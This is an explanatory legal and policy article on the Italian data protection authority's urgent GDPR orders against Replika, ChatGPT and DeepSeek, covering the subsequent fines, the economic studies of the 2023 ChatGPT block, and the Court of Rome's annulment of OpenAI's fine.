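# Italy's Garante and its urgent GDPR orders against AI developers

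## The legal powers behind an urgent order

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) is Italy's data protection authority. Between February 2023 and January 2025 it issued urgent orders against the companies behind three artificial intelligence services: Replika, a companion chatbot from the American firm Luka; ChatGPT, from OpenAI; and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each case the Garante ordered the company, before finishing its investigation, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It later fined Luka and OpenAI, and in March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled OpenAI's fine.

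The Garante issued the three orders under the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied across the European Union since 2018. It relied on Article 58(2)(f), an ordinary enforcement power, rather than Article 66, "Urgency procedure", which people often link with the orders. The choice affects how long an order can last, whom the authority has to inform and whether the measure can extend to the rest of Europe.

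### Who the Garante is and whom it can reach

A panel of four leads the Garante. Under the Italian Privacy Code (*Codice in materia di protezione dei dati personali*, the Garante's consolidated text, 2020), each chamber of parliament elects two members for a single seven-year term. The four choose one of themselves as president, and the president's vote decides ties. A permanent staff, the Office, carries out the investigations.

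The authority's remit depends on two broad definitions in Article 4 of the GDPR. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing is almost anything done with such data, including collecting, storing, consulting, using, passing on and erasing them. A chatbot company processes personal data when it keeps its users' email addresses and conversations, and also when it gathers web pages that mention people and trains a model on them, even if those people have never used the chatbot. This breadth is why an order about data can shut down a service, since a chatbot cannot answer a user without handling what the user has typed.

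The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how personal data is processed. A controller does not need an office in Europe to be covered. Article 3(2) extends the regulation to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the Union, or that monitor the behaviour of people there. According to the regulation's recitals, a website that Europeans can open is not enough; there have to be signs that the company means to serve them. DeepSeek disputed this point, telling the Garante that it had never entered the Italian market. The Garante answered in its order, the *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, that the service was still available to people in Italy through the website, and applied Article 3(2)(a).

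### The limitation order

Article 58(2) lists corrective powers, from warnings and reprimands to fines. Point (f) allows an authority to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The authority can therefore forbid one use of the data, the use of one group's data, or all processing. It can also choose how long the restriction lasts, since the text sets no maximum for a temporary limitation and requires no end date.

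The GDPR's recitals call for measures to be necessary and proportionate, and for a hearing before an authority takes a measure that would harm someone's position. Article 166(5) of Italy's Privacy Code loosens the hearing requirement. The Office must notify a company of the alleged violations before the Garante adopts a corrective measure, unless prior notice would be incompatible with the measure's nature and purpose. An order meant to stop a risk at once fits that exception fairly easily.

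Which national authority may use the power is a separate question, and for large technology companies it is usually the harder one.

### The one-stop-shop

Under Article 55, each authority exercises its powers in its own country. With that rule alone, some thirty regulators would investigate the same conduct by a company active across Europe. Article 56 therefore gives cross-border cases to a lead authority, that of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. For Meta, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission. Other authorities keep cases that concern only an establishment in their country or substantially affect only people there.

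Under Article 60, the lead authority investigates, shares its findings with the other authorities concerned and sends them a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision. This procedure spares companies from contradictory orders, but it is slow, and an authority that sees harm on its own territory may have to wait a long time for the lead authority in another country to act.

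### Article 66, step by step

Article 66 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* lets an authority skip the cooperation procedure and adopt provisional measures immediately. It may do this only in exceptional circumstances, when it considers that there is an urgent need to protect people's rights and freedoms. The measures have effect only on the authority's own territory and for a stated period of no more than three months. The authority must send them, with its reasons, to the other authorities concerned, the EDPB and the European Commission without delay.

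If three months of measures in one country will not solve the problem, the authority can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision on final measures. The EDPB has two weeks to answer and decides by simple majority, as the German consultancy DATUREX explains in *Art. 66 GDPR*. A binding decision can oblige the lead authority to act for all of Europe. Any authority can also make such a request when the competent authority has failed to act in an urgent situation.

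Norway's case against Meta went through nearly all of these stages. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. On 14 July 2023 its authority, Datatilsynet, temporarily banned Meta from relying on contract or legitimate interest as the legal basis for processing Norwegians' data for behavioural advertising, which is chosen by tracking what people do. According to the *Årsmelding 2024* (2025) of Personvernnemnda, Norway's privacy appeals board, Datatilsynet based the ban on Article 66(1) together with Article 58(2)(f). Article 58(2)(f) gives authorities the power to ban processing, and Article 66 allowed Datatilsynet to use that power even though it was not the lead authority.

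The ban applied from 4 August, as The Next Web reported in *Norway bans behavioural ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2023). Meta did not comply, and on 7 August Datatilsynet imposed a daily fine of one million kroner. Meta also went to court, but the Oslo District Court refused to suspend the ban on 6 September, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP in *Meta denied appeal of Norway DPA's behavioral advertising ban* (2023).

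With the three months running out, Datatilsynet asked the EDPB on 26 September for final measures covering the whole European Economic Area. The EDPB (2023) agreed on 27 October and instructed the Irish authority to impose a ban. It found that the infringement was continuing and noted that the Irish authority had missed the deadline for answering a Norwegian request for assistance, which creates a presumption of urgency under Article 61(8). The Irish authority adopted its decision on 10 November, a week after the Norwegian ban had lapsed on 3 November, the expiry date given in IAPP's *Norway DPA seeks binding decision against Meta's alleged behavioral advertising*.

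Article 66 therefore turned a national ban into a European one, though with a gap between the two. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (European Parliament and Council, 2025) should make such gaps rarer. It will require an authority to send its request at least four weeks before its provisional measures expire. If the EDPB orders final measures, the authority that receives the decision will have to adopt them before the provisional ones expire. These provisions cover requests made after 2 April 2027.

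The daily fine fared worse than the ban. Personvernnemnda annulled it in June 2024 because it found no basis in Norwegian law for using such fines to enforce an Article 66 order. An authority can therefore have the power under European law to impose a ban but lack the power under national law to enforce it.

### What the Garante cited, from TikTok to DeepSeek

The Garante had used Article 66 two years before the first of its AI orders. On 22 January 2021, after press reports that a ten-year-old girl had died imitating something connected with TikTok, it barred the video platform from processing the data of users in Italy whose age was not certain. The order, the *Provvedimento del 22 gennaio 2021*, cites Article 66(1) alongside Article 58(2)(f). The Garante quoted the urgency clause, set an end date of 15 February and undertook to inform the other authorities concerned, the EDPB and the Commission.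 It also recorded that on 22 December 2020 the Irish authority had told it that TikTok Ireland could count as the company's main establishment. That would make the Irish authority the lead authority, so the Garante needed a way to act without waiting for it.

TikTok began asking users to re-enter their dates of birth on 9 February. Because it had had little time to judge the result, the Garante extended the measure to 15 March in its *Provvedimento dell'11 febbraio 2021*, again under both articles. The restriction lasted less than eight weeks in total, well within the three-month limit.

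In the *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, the Garante imposed the limitation on Replika "under Article 58(2)(f)" and cited no other GDPR provision as the source of its power to do so. It used the same wording against ChatGPT in its *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023*, and again against DeepSeek. The three orders contain no reference to Article 66, no expiry date and no undertaking to notify the EDPB or the Commission. All three contain the words "in via d'urgenza" (as a matter of urgency), which probably explains the confusion with Article 66's urgency procedure.

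| Order | GDPR power cited | End date | Adopted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 22 January 2021 | Articles 58(2)(f) and 66(1) | 15 February 2021, later 15 March | Full panel |
| Replika, 2 February 2023 | Article 58(2)(f) | None | President |
| ChatGPT, 30 March 2023 | Article 58(2)(f) | None | President |
| DeepSeek, 30 January 2025 | Article 58(2)(f) | None; the limitation is "definitive" | Full panel |

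The Garante did not explain the omission in any of the three orders. The likely reason, inferred here, is that it had no lead authority to bypass. Luka and OpenAI were American companies and DeepSeek's operators were Chinese, and none of them had an EU establishment that a regulator had recognised. The GDPR's definitions support this reading. Article 4(23) defines cross-border processing in terms of a company's establishments in the Union, either several of them or a single one whose activities affect people in more than one country. If a company has no establishment there, its processing does not meet the definition, so Article 56 assigns no lead authority and only the territorial rule in Article 55 applies. Such a company must appoint a representative under Article 27 as a contact person, which DeepSeek had not done, but a representative does not count as an establishment.

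The closest thing to a confirmation comes from the litigation over OpenAI's fine. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) reports the Garante's argument that nobody could identify a lead authority when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so each national authority held full powers over processing on its own territory. The Garante was defending the fine, not the urgent order, but the reasoning applies to the order too.

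OpenAI is the least clear-cut of the three cases. It formed its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's order, so one could argue that it already had an establishment. However, the Irish authority recognised it only on 15 February 2024, and the Tribunale di Roma treated the later date as decisive. On the court's dating, the urgent order came well within the period when the Garante could act alone.

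Because the Garante acted outside Article 66, its orders in Italy did not expire after three months. However, it had no way to extend them to the rest of Europe, since only an authority that has taken a measure under Article 66(1) can ask the EDPB for final measures under Article 66(2), as Norway did.

### The president's power to act alone

The Garante could issue its first two AI orders quickly because of a purely Italian rule. Article 5(8) of its Regulation 1/2000, which governs its internal organisation, lets the president take a measure that would normally belong to the panel when a case is too urgent for the panel to meet in time. The panel must ratify the measure at its first available meeting, within thirty days. Otherwise, the measure retroactively loses its effect from the moment the president adopted it.

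The president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the Replika and ChatGPT orders alone and cited this rule in both. The *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* records that the panel's members ratified the ChatGPT order on 8 April, nine days after he signed it. The DeepSeek order needed no ratification because all four members adopted it at a meeting two days after the Garante first wrote to the company.

Article 5(8) and Article 66 deal with separate issues in urgent cases. The first is an Italian rule on who inside the Garante may sign an urgent order. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, the issue is whether an authority may act at all when the case belongs to another country's authority.

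### Penalties and appeals

A company that ignores a limitation order risks two kinds of penalty, and the Garante cited both in each of its AI orders. Article 83(5)(e) of the GDPR allows a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 170 of the Privacy Code makes disobedience a crime, punishable by three months to two years in prison. An amendment in late 2021 narrowed the offence to cases where the disobedience causes concrete harm to someone whose data are involved, and prosecutors can act only if that person files a complaint.

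Article 78 of the GDPR guarantees the right to challenge an authority's binding decisions in court. In Italy the appeal goes to the ordinary civil courts, under Article 152 of the Privacy Code and Article 10 of Legislative Decree 150 of 2011. A company has thirty days from receiving the order to appeal, or sixty if it is based abroad, as Luka, OpenAI and DeepSeek all were. The orders direct the appeal to the court of the place where the controller resides, which is awkward for a company with no Italian seat. OpenAI later challenged its fine in the court in Rome.

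## The orders against Replika and ChatGPT in 2023

Luka, the first company to receive one of these orders, makes Replika, an app that generates a "virtual friend" that users can set up as a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. Luka promoted it as a way to lift one's mood, calm anxiety and look for love. The Garante took an interest after journalists tested the app and reported risks to children and to emotionally fragile people. Eight weeks after ordering Luka to stop, the Garante gave OpenAI the same order, on thinner evidence and with far more public attention.

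### Replika

The Garante based order 39 of 2 February entirely on publicly available evidence. Besides the press tests, it cited user reviews in the two main app stores that complained of sexually inappropriate content. It also checked the sign-up process and found that Luka asked only for a name, an e-mail address and a gender. The app did nothing even when users told the chatbot they were minors. Luka's age rules were also inconsistent. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while the terms of service barred only children under 13 and allowed older minors to use it with a parent's permission.

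The Garante found that Luka's privacy policy left out essential information, above all about its use of children's data, in breach of Article 13 of the GDPR. Without that information the Garante could not tell which legal basis Luka was relying on, but it ruled out a contract with minors, because under Italian law they cannot make a contract for a service that involves handing over a good deal of personal data. It concluded that Luka was also infringing Articles 5 (general principles), 6 (legal basis), 8 (children's consent), 9 (sensitive data, such as data on health or sex life) and 25 (data protection by design).

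Although the main concern was children, the limitation covered every user in Italy. The Garante cited the infringements as a whole and the lack of any age check, without which Luka could not tell minors from adults.

Luka complied by blocking access from Italy in the app and on its website. *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante's final decision in the case, recounts that Luka then spent several months trying to get the order lifted. On 31 March it argued that it offered the service only to adults, that its contract with them was a valid legal basis, and that users gave explicit consent by volunteering sensitive details. It repeated the request on 26 April. On 8 May it also claimed that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, which might have given the Dutch authority the lead, but the Garante kept the case. After a hearing on 31 May, Luka also offered to end sexual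 conversations for users in Italy and keep romantic ones for a paid version, where the payment card would serve as an extra check on age.

On 22 June the Garante suspended the limitation through order 280, on six conditions. Order 39 had told Luka only to stop, whereas order 280 set out what it had to do to start again. By 28 July Luka had to:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered;
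- put an age gate on every registration page;
- add a "cooling-off period", so that a child whom the gate had turned away could not simply type in another date of birth;
- give people an easy way to exercise their data protection rights.

The other two conditions required Luka to submit plans fifteen days before the service reopened, one for keeping out under-18s, possibly by analysing the language of their messages, and one for letting users flag inappropriate replies. Luka reported on 14 July that it had built everything, including a 24-hour cooling-off period, and would switch it on in Italy when the service returned. But the Garante continued its investigation and eventually fined the company.

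### ChatGPT: four grounds and a data breach

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen names, e-mail addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Ten days after the bug, the Garante's president signed order 112.

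In that order, the Garante (2023) listed four failings:

- OpenAI gave no information about its use of personal data, either to ChatGPT's users or to the other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data and training its algorithms on them.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
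- OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but it checked nobody's age, which exposed younger children to unsuitable replies.

The Garante found infringements of Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25. It supported these findings with much less evidence than in the Replika case, citing media reports and a check of its own but giving no example of a false statement or an unsuitable reply. The first ground was open to the objection that OpenAI did publish a privacy policy. The jurist Vitalba Azzollini, in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, answered that the policy lacked essential elements. For instance, OpenAI said it used data to develop and improve the system but did not rule out other purposes.

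The order does not mention the data breach. The Garante mentioned it in the next day's press release, which VareseNews (2023) reproduced, and in its 2024 decision it traced the investigation to news of the bug. The breach therefore prompted the case but was not one of its grounds. None of the four failings concerned the leak, and the Garante did not cite Article 32, the GDPR's main provision on security.

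### From a limitation to a block

Order 112 limited processing but did not require OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline in Italy. OpenAI took it offline there on 31 March by blocking Italian internet addresses (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*).

Azzollini emphasised this distinction. In her view, OpenAI could have kept the service running without the data covered by the order, and its decision not to do so suggested that it could not isolate those data. If so, it also could not meet its GDPR obligation to honour individuals' requests for correction or erasure.

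Her inference about training data is serious, but it is too generous to the Garante as an explanation of the block. The order restricted the use of all personal data of people in Italy, including what they typed into the chatbot, which left OpenAI little choice but to turn them away. The Garante's own press release opened with the words "Stop a ChatGPT". The block was also poorly suited to the complaint about training, because someone in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Milan whose data OpenAI had perhaps collected years before.

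### The bargaining of April 2023

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April to propose a meeting. The next day the Garante sent it questions about how ChatGPT worked, what the company told people, how it kept out children under 13 and what had happened on 20 March. On 5 April the panel and OpenAI's senior managers met by video. In letters on 6 and 7 April, OpenAI offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the limitation. The panel instead ratified it on 8 April.

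The Garante also faced political pressure. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, told Reuters he hoped young people, companies and start-ups could use ChatGPT again as soon as possible, because otherwise Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe.

On 11 April the Garante adopted order 114, which set nine conditions. It would suspend the limitation once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April.

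| Subject | What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (conditions 1 and 4) | A notice on training for users and non-users, with a link that people see before registering | 30 April | Notice published, links added |
| Legal basis (5) | No reliance on contract for training on users' data; consent or legitimate interest instead | 30 April | Legitimate interest |
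| Individual rights (2, 3 and 6) | Tools for objecting to training, and for correcting false output or, failing that, erasing the data | 30 April | Forms for objection and erasure; correction still under study |
| Age gate (7) | A gate that excludes minors by their stated age | 30 April | A gate that excludes under-13s |
| Age verification (8) | A plan, with a start by 30 September | 31 May | Options in May, a supplier in September |
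| Publicity (9) | A campaign in all the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | An interview, newspaper advertisements and a web page |

The condition on legal basis affected several of the others. The Garante let OpenAI choose the basis but reserved the right to review the choice later. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, which allows a company to process data without consent if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own, and which gives those people a right to object. The Garante had asked for a tool that would let users object if OpenAI chose this basis. It also asked for one for non-users, whose data had come from third parties, whichever basis OpenAI chose.

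The Garante made a concession on inaccurate output. OpenAI had to let people have false statements about them corrected, but it could erase their data instead where the state of the art made correction impossible. This fallback was likely to be important, because a language model does not keep its statements about a person in a record that someone can open and amend. In its reply of 28 April, OpenAI said that it was still researching correction and that people could meanwhile send requests by e-mail or through its form.

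ChatGPT came back the same day. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI promised a more visible privacy policy and a new form that people in the EU could use to refuse the use of their data for training. The Garante accepted a weaker age gate than it had asked for. Condition 7 called for a gate that would exclude everyone under 18, but OpenAI's let in 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had agreed, without verifying this.

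OpenAI and the Garante disagreed over the two conditions that fell due after the service returned. For the publicity campaign, OpenAI arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica*, and placed advertisements in that paper and *La Stampa*. On 18 May the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then proposed radio and television messages. In June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended public, and it refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

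On 31 May, OpenAI proposed five methods of age verification, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks, and noted that Europe had no common position on the matter. The Garante told it to make its own choice by 30 September. On 29 September, OpenAI named the British company Yoti, which would check users' identity documents or estimate their age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years. A week later, the Garante sent further questions about the system.

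### How long the limitations lasted

The ChatGPT limitation was in force for about four weeks, from 30 March to 28 April. Article 66 would have allowed three months, so the choice of legal power did not affect how long the limitation lasted.

The choice did matter for Replika. The limitation lasted 140 days, until the Garante suspended it on 22 June, whereas an Article 66 measure would have lapsed after three months, at the beginning of May. By then Luka had twice asked the Garante to lift the order and had not yet had its hearing. It gave up sexual conversations in Italy only on 14 June, six weeks after an Article 66 measure would have lapsed. Luka might have made the same offer anyway, but an expiry date would have given it more reason to wait.

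### The complaint that the urgency was unexplained

Within days of the ChatGPT order, a lawyer raised a procedural objection on the mailing list of the Nexa Center, a research centre in Turin. The lawyer pointed out that the president had acted alone, on the ground that the case was too urgent for the panel to meet, but had not explained the urgency in the order. The text confirms this. The Garante quoted the rule on urgent cases and stated that its conditions were met "on the basis of the foregoing", which consists of the four failings.

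Antonio (2023), another participant in the discussion, replied that the breach of 20 March was probably the reason, since the Garante had mentioned it in the press release. This plausibly explains the order but is a weak defence of it, because a press release cannot supply reasons missing from an order, and OpenAI had already fixed the bug. The Garante also did not treat the breach as the source of the urgency afterwards. In its press release *ChatGPT* (2023), issued on 12 April, it said that the urgency would end once OpenAI met the conditions due by 30 April, none of which dealt with security.

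A better reply comes from the order. If young children were getting unsuitable answers and OpenAI was checking nobody's age, the harm continued every day that the service ran, which is a reason to act before an investigation ends. This does not fully explain why the panel's four members could not meet first, given that ChatGPT had been available since November 2022 and that the full panel acted within two days in the DeepSeek case. The complaint about reasons is therefore fair, although it mattered less in practice once the panel had ratified the order.

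Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, made a broader criticism in WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023). He objected that the Garante had acted without consulting the people affected or elected officials, and argued that regulators should always weigh costs against benefits. Azzollini had already taken the opposing view in April, arguing that an authority must apply the law, and must protect people's rights before it talks to the company. The GDPR calls for proportionate measures, but not for an economic assessment of each order.

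### What the block cost, and who got round it

Economists had a rare natural experiment because Italy suddenly lost ChatGPT while its neighbours kept it. Their results are from the spring of 2023, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and few firms had built their work around it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published a first estimate of the block's effect while it was still in place. They followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared changes in Italy with those in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software fell by about 50% over the first two working days, then recovered. The paper used several measures, and this one gave the most striking result. The same users' total activity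 did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a revision of the earlier study, did not reproduce its headline figure. The revision used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered the four working days on either side of the block's start. It found no significant effect on overall output, though Italian users became less likely to close "issues", the entries in which programmers track bugs and tasks.

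More surprisingly, less experienced programmers seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The first result is statistically fragile, but the second holds up after a correction for testing many outcomes. The study's suggested explanation is that beginners had been losing time on code whose faults they could not recognise, but it could not rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction. Programmers in Italy could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, so the study does not measure the effect of losing all AI help.

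Both versions of the study contain the same evidence of evasion. Users could get past the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which made them appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. Google's index of searches for VPNs, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points above that estimate on Monday 3 April and about 21 points above it on average over the week. People who search for a VPN don't necessarily use one, but use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the Tor anonymity network, also rose by about 9%. People who got past the block continued to give OpenAI their data without the protection the Garante had meant to provide.

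The largest estimate of economic harm comes from the stock market. Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They classed firms in information and professional services as exposed, because ChatGPT could do or speed up many tasks in those industries. Exposed Italian firms lost about 9% relative to their matches during the block, and smaller and younger firms also did worse than larger and older ones. The overall Italian market showed no significant reaction.

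A loss of 9% is hard to attribute to four weeks without a chatbot, particularly since staff could still reach it through a VPN. If lost access were the cause, prices should also have recovered when ChatGPT returned, but the authors found no notable reversal in the following two months. They suggest that investors had become uncertain about future regulation. Another problem specific to those Italian industries could have caused the same drop, although the authors found no similar drop when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022.

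In a later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues make a tighter comparison between financial analysts in Italy and analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies. They report that during the block, analysts in Italy used less AI, judging by software that detects AI-written text, and issued fewer earnings forecasts than the analysts abroad. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened.

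## DeepSeek, the fines and the Court of Rome, 2024 to 2026

On 20 December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the outcome of the investigation behind the ChatGPT order. Less than six weeks later it issued its third urgent order against an AI developer, this time against DeepSeek, and it has not publicly indicated that it has lifted that order. The Court of Rome overturned the OpenAI fine in March 2026, holding that the case had passed to the Irish authority more than eight months before the Garante decided it.

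### Order 33 against DeepSeek

DeepSeek had just released its chatbot worldwide, and millions of people had downloaded it within days. On 28 January 2025 the Garante wrote to the two Chinese companies that run it, Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek. According to its press release *IA* (2025), the Garante asked what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. It also asked what they trained the system on and, if they had scraped the web, how they informed people who had never registered. The companies had 20 days to answer.

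They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores but the website still worked. DeepSeek was restricting new registrations, which it blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks" rather than any withdrawal from Italy, and existing users could still log in.

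The Garante concluded from this that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy, and that the GDPR therefore applied under Article 3(2)(a). Under the regulation's recitals, a working website is weak evidence on its own. The app's removal from the Italian stores is better evidence, because the companies could only remove it if they had been offering it there. The Garante recorded the removal but did not draw that inference.

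The Garante found most of the breaches by reading DeepSeek's privacy policy. The policy was incomplete and available only in English (Articles 12 to 14), and it did not give a legal basis for each use of the data (Article 6). The Garante held that these gaps also made it harder for people to exercise their rights. DeepSeek had appointed no EU representative (Article 27), and its reply had left the main questions unanswered, which the Garante treated as a failure to cooperate (Article 31). The Garante also found a breach of the security rules in Article 32 because DeepSeek stored the data in China. This finding is the least developed, as the order identifies no weakness in how DeepSeek protected the data there. Another sign of haste is that the order dates the privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order itself.

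In order 33, the Garante imposed a "definitive" limitation while its investigation was still open, and reserved the right to decide otherwise at the end. This is the order's oddest feature, since one would expect a definitive limitation to follow a finished investigation. The most sensible reading is that the limitation runs until the Garante changes it. Luka and OpenAI received provisional orders and later a list of conditions for resuming service, but order 33 sets out no such route for DeepSeek.

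The label also makes the order easier to attack, because the exception that lets the Garante skip prior notice of the alleged breaches is easier to justify for a temporary measure than for a lasting ban. In the Garante's defence, waiting out the 20 days would probably have achieved little, because the companies had already denied that the GDPR applied to them.

### What the Garante could enforce

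Order 33 bound only the two companies. It did not require Italian internet providers to block the website, so DeepSeek had to decide whether to turn away visitors from Italy. If it refused, the Garante could fine it and prosecutors might be able to bring charges, but both are hard to do against companies in China with no representative in the EU. The most visible change for people in Italy, the removal of the app, came before the order.

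It is therefore unclear how much the order achieved. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ban as continuing and DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market". A continuing ban fits the public record, but the claim of exclusion goes further than the evidence, because DeepSeek's website was open on the day of the order. In the press summary of its *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, published in July 2026, the Garante mentioned the order but did not say whether DeepSeek had obeyed it or how the investigation stood.

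### The fines, and a case without an urgent order

The Garante has fined three companies that offer AI chatbots, two of them after urgent orders.

| Company | Decision | Fine | Earlier urgent order | Court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 2 November 2024 | €15 million | March 2023 | Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 |
| Luka (Replika) | 10 April 2025 | €5 million | February 2023 | Pending |
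| Character Technologies (Character.AI) | 3 July 2026 | €158,000 | None | None reported |

OpenAI's fine, in decision 755, combined three sums, one of which was €9 million for poor information, the lack of age checks and the lack of a documented legal basis for training. On the legal basis, the Garante found only that OpenAI could not show it had chosen one before it started processing. It did not rule that OpenAI could never rely on legitimate interest. OpenAI began its assessment of legitimate interest on 11 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

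The Garante fined OpenAI a further €320,000 over the data leak of March 2023, which may have affected 440 users in Italy. OpenAI had reported the leak within the 72-hour limit, but to an authority that lacked jurisdiction at the time. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the publicity campaign that OpenAI had run without the Garante's agreement. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

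The total was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum article questions whether it was proportionate, since Clearview AI, a company notorious for mass biometric surveillance, had been fined only slightly more, at €20 million. The Garante justified the amount partly by how many people were affected, including 1.8 million monthly users in Italy and potentially anyone in the country whose information was on the public web. It gave OpenAI no credit for the short duration of the main breaches, from 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023, because they had ended only when it issued the urgent order.

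When it fined Luka, the Garante confirmed its main findings from the Replika order, on legal basis, privacy information and age checks, according to the EDPB's notice *AI*. In its press release *AI* (2025), the Garante also announced a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. Luka has challenged the fine in court. The case is pending, and the additional penalty of publishing the decision does not apply in the meantime, according to a note on the Garante's decision.

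Character.AI, where users create and chat with virtual characters, raised many of the same concerns about children as Replika. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority investigation into Character Technologies* dates the start of the investigation to 7 November 2024 and lists nothing between then and the July 2026 fine. The Garante's *Press Room*, a selection of its announcements in English, also includes no urgent order against the company.

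The absence of an order is striking because the Garante had direct evidence of a problem. Character Technologies had said it blocked users under 16 in the European Economic Area, but the Garante found in an April 2025 test that a user in Italy who gave their age as 15 could still register (Mancino 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele*). The Garante did not order the company to fix its age checks until more than a year later.

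Changes the company made during the investigation may explain the milder treatment. Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026) reports that the Garante took them into account. The Garante still found shortcomings in the privacy notice and the protection of minors, and it held that the company had been late to assess the risks and appoint an EU representative. Character Technologies had 120 days to report on three improvements: working age checks, an effective cooling-off period for children it had turned away, and private profiles for minors by default. The list of infringements in Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000* (2026) suggests that, unlike OpenAI and Luka, the company was not fined under Article 6.

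The Garante continued to use urgent measures. On 3 October 2025 it announced an immediate stop to Clothoff, an app that turns pictures of clothed people into fake nude images. The stop was provisional and applied to the app's operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands. The Garante acted after many press reports about people, most of them women and some of them minors, whose images had been used without consent.

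### How OpenAI won in Rome

OpenAI could have settled by paying half the fine within sixty days, but instead it raised ten objections before the Court of Rome. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 a single judge, Damiana Colla, upheld the first objection, that the Garante had lacked competence, and did not examine the other nine.

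The result turned on the order of events:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launched ChatGPT without an establishment in the EU.
- 24 March 2023: it formed its Irish subsidiary.
- 30 March 2023: the Garante issued the urgent order.
- 26 January 2024: the Garante formally notified OpenAI of the alleged breaches.
- 15 February 2024: the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment.
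- 2 November 2024: the Garante adopted the fine.

The Garante took almost ten months to move from the urgent order to formal charges. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI gained recognition in Ireland, which brought it under the one-stop-shop. If the Garante had reached a final decision before 15 February 2024, the court's reasoning would not have applied to that decision.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that OpenAI had completed before that date, because the rules in force at the time of a breach determine who may punish it. These included OpenAI's failure to notify the Garante of the data leak within 72 hours. The Garante accepted that Ireland should deal with ongoing breaches, and it referred the question of ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people to the Irish authority.

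Both sides relied on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, a non-binding text about companies that acquire or move their main establishment during an investigation. Under the opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority, which continues it in cooperation with the other authorities. Competence can change until there is a final decision. The Garante cited the opinion's statement that the issues "mainly" concern continuing breaches, and inferred that cases about finished breaches stay with the authority already handling them.

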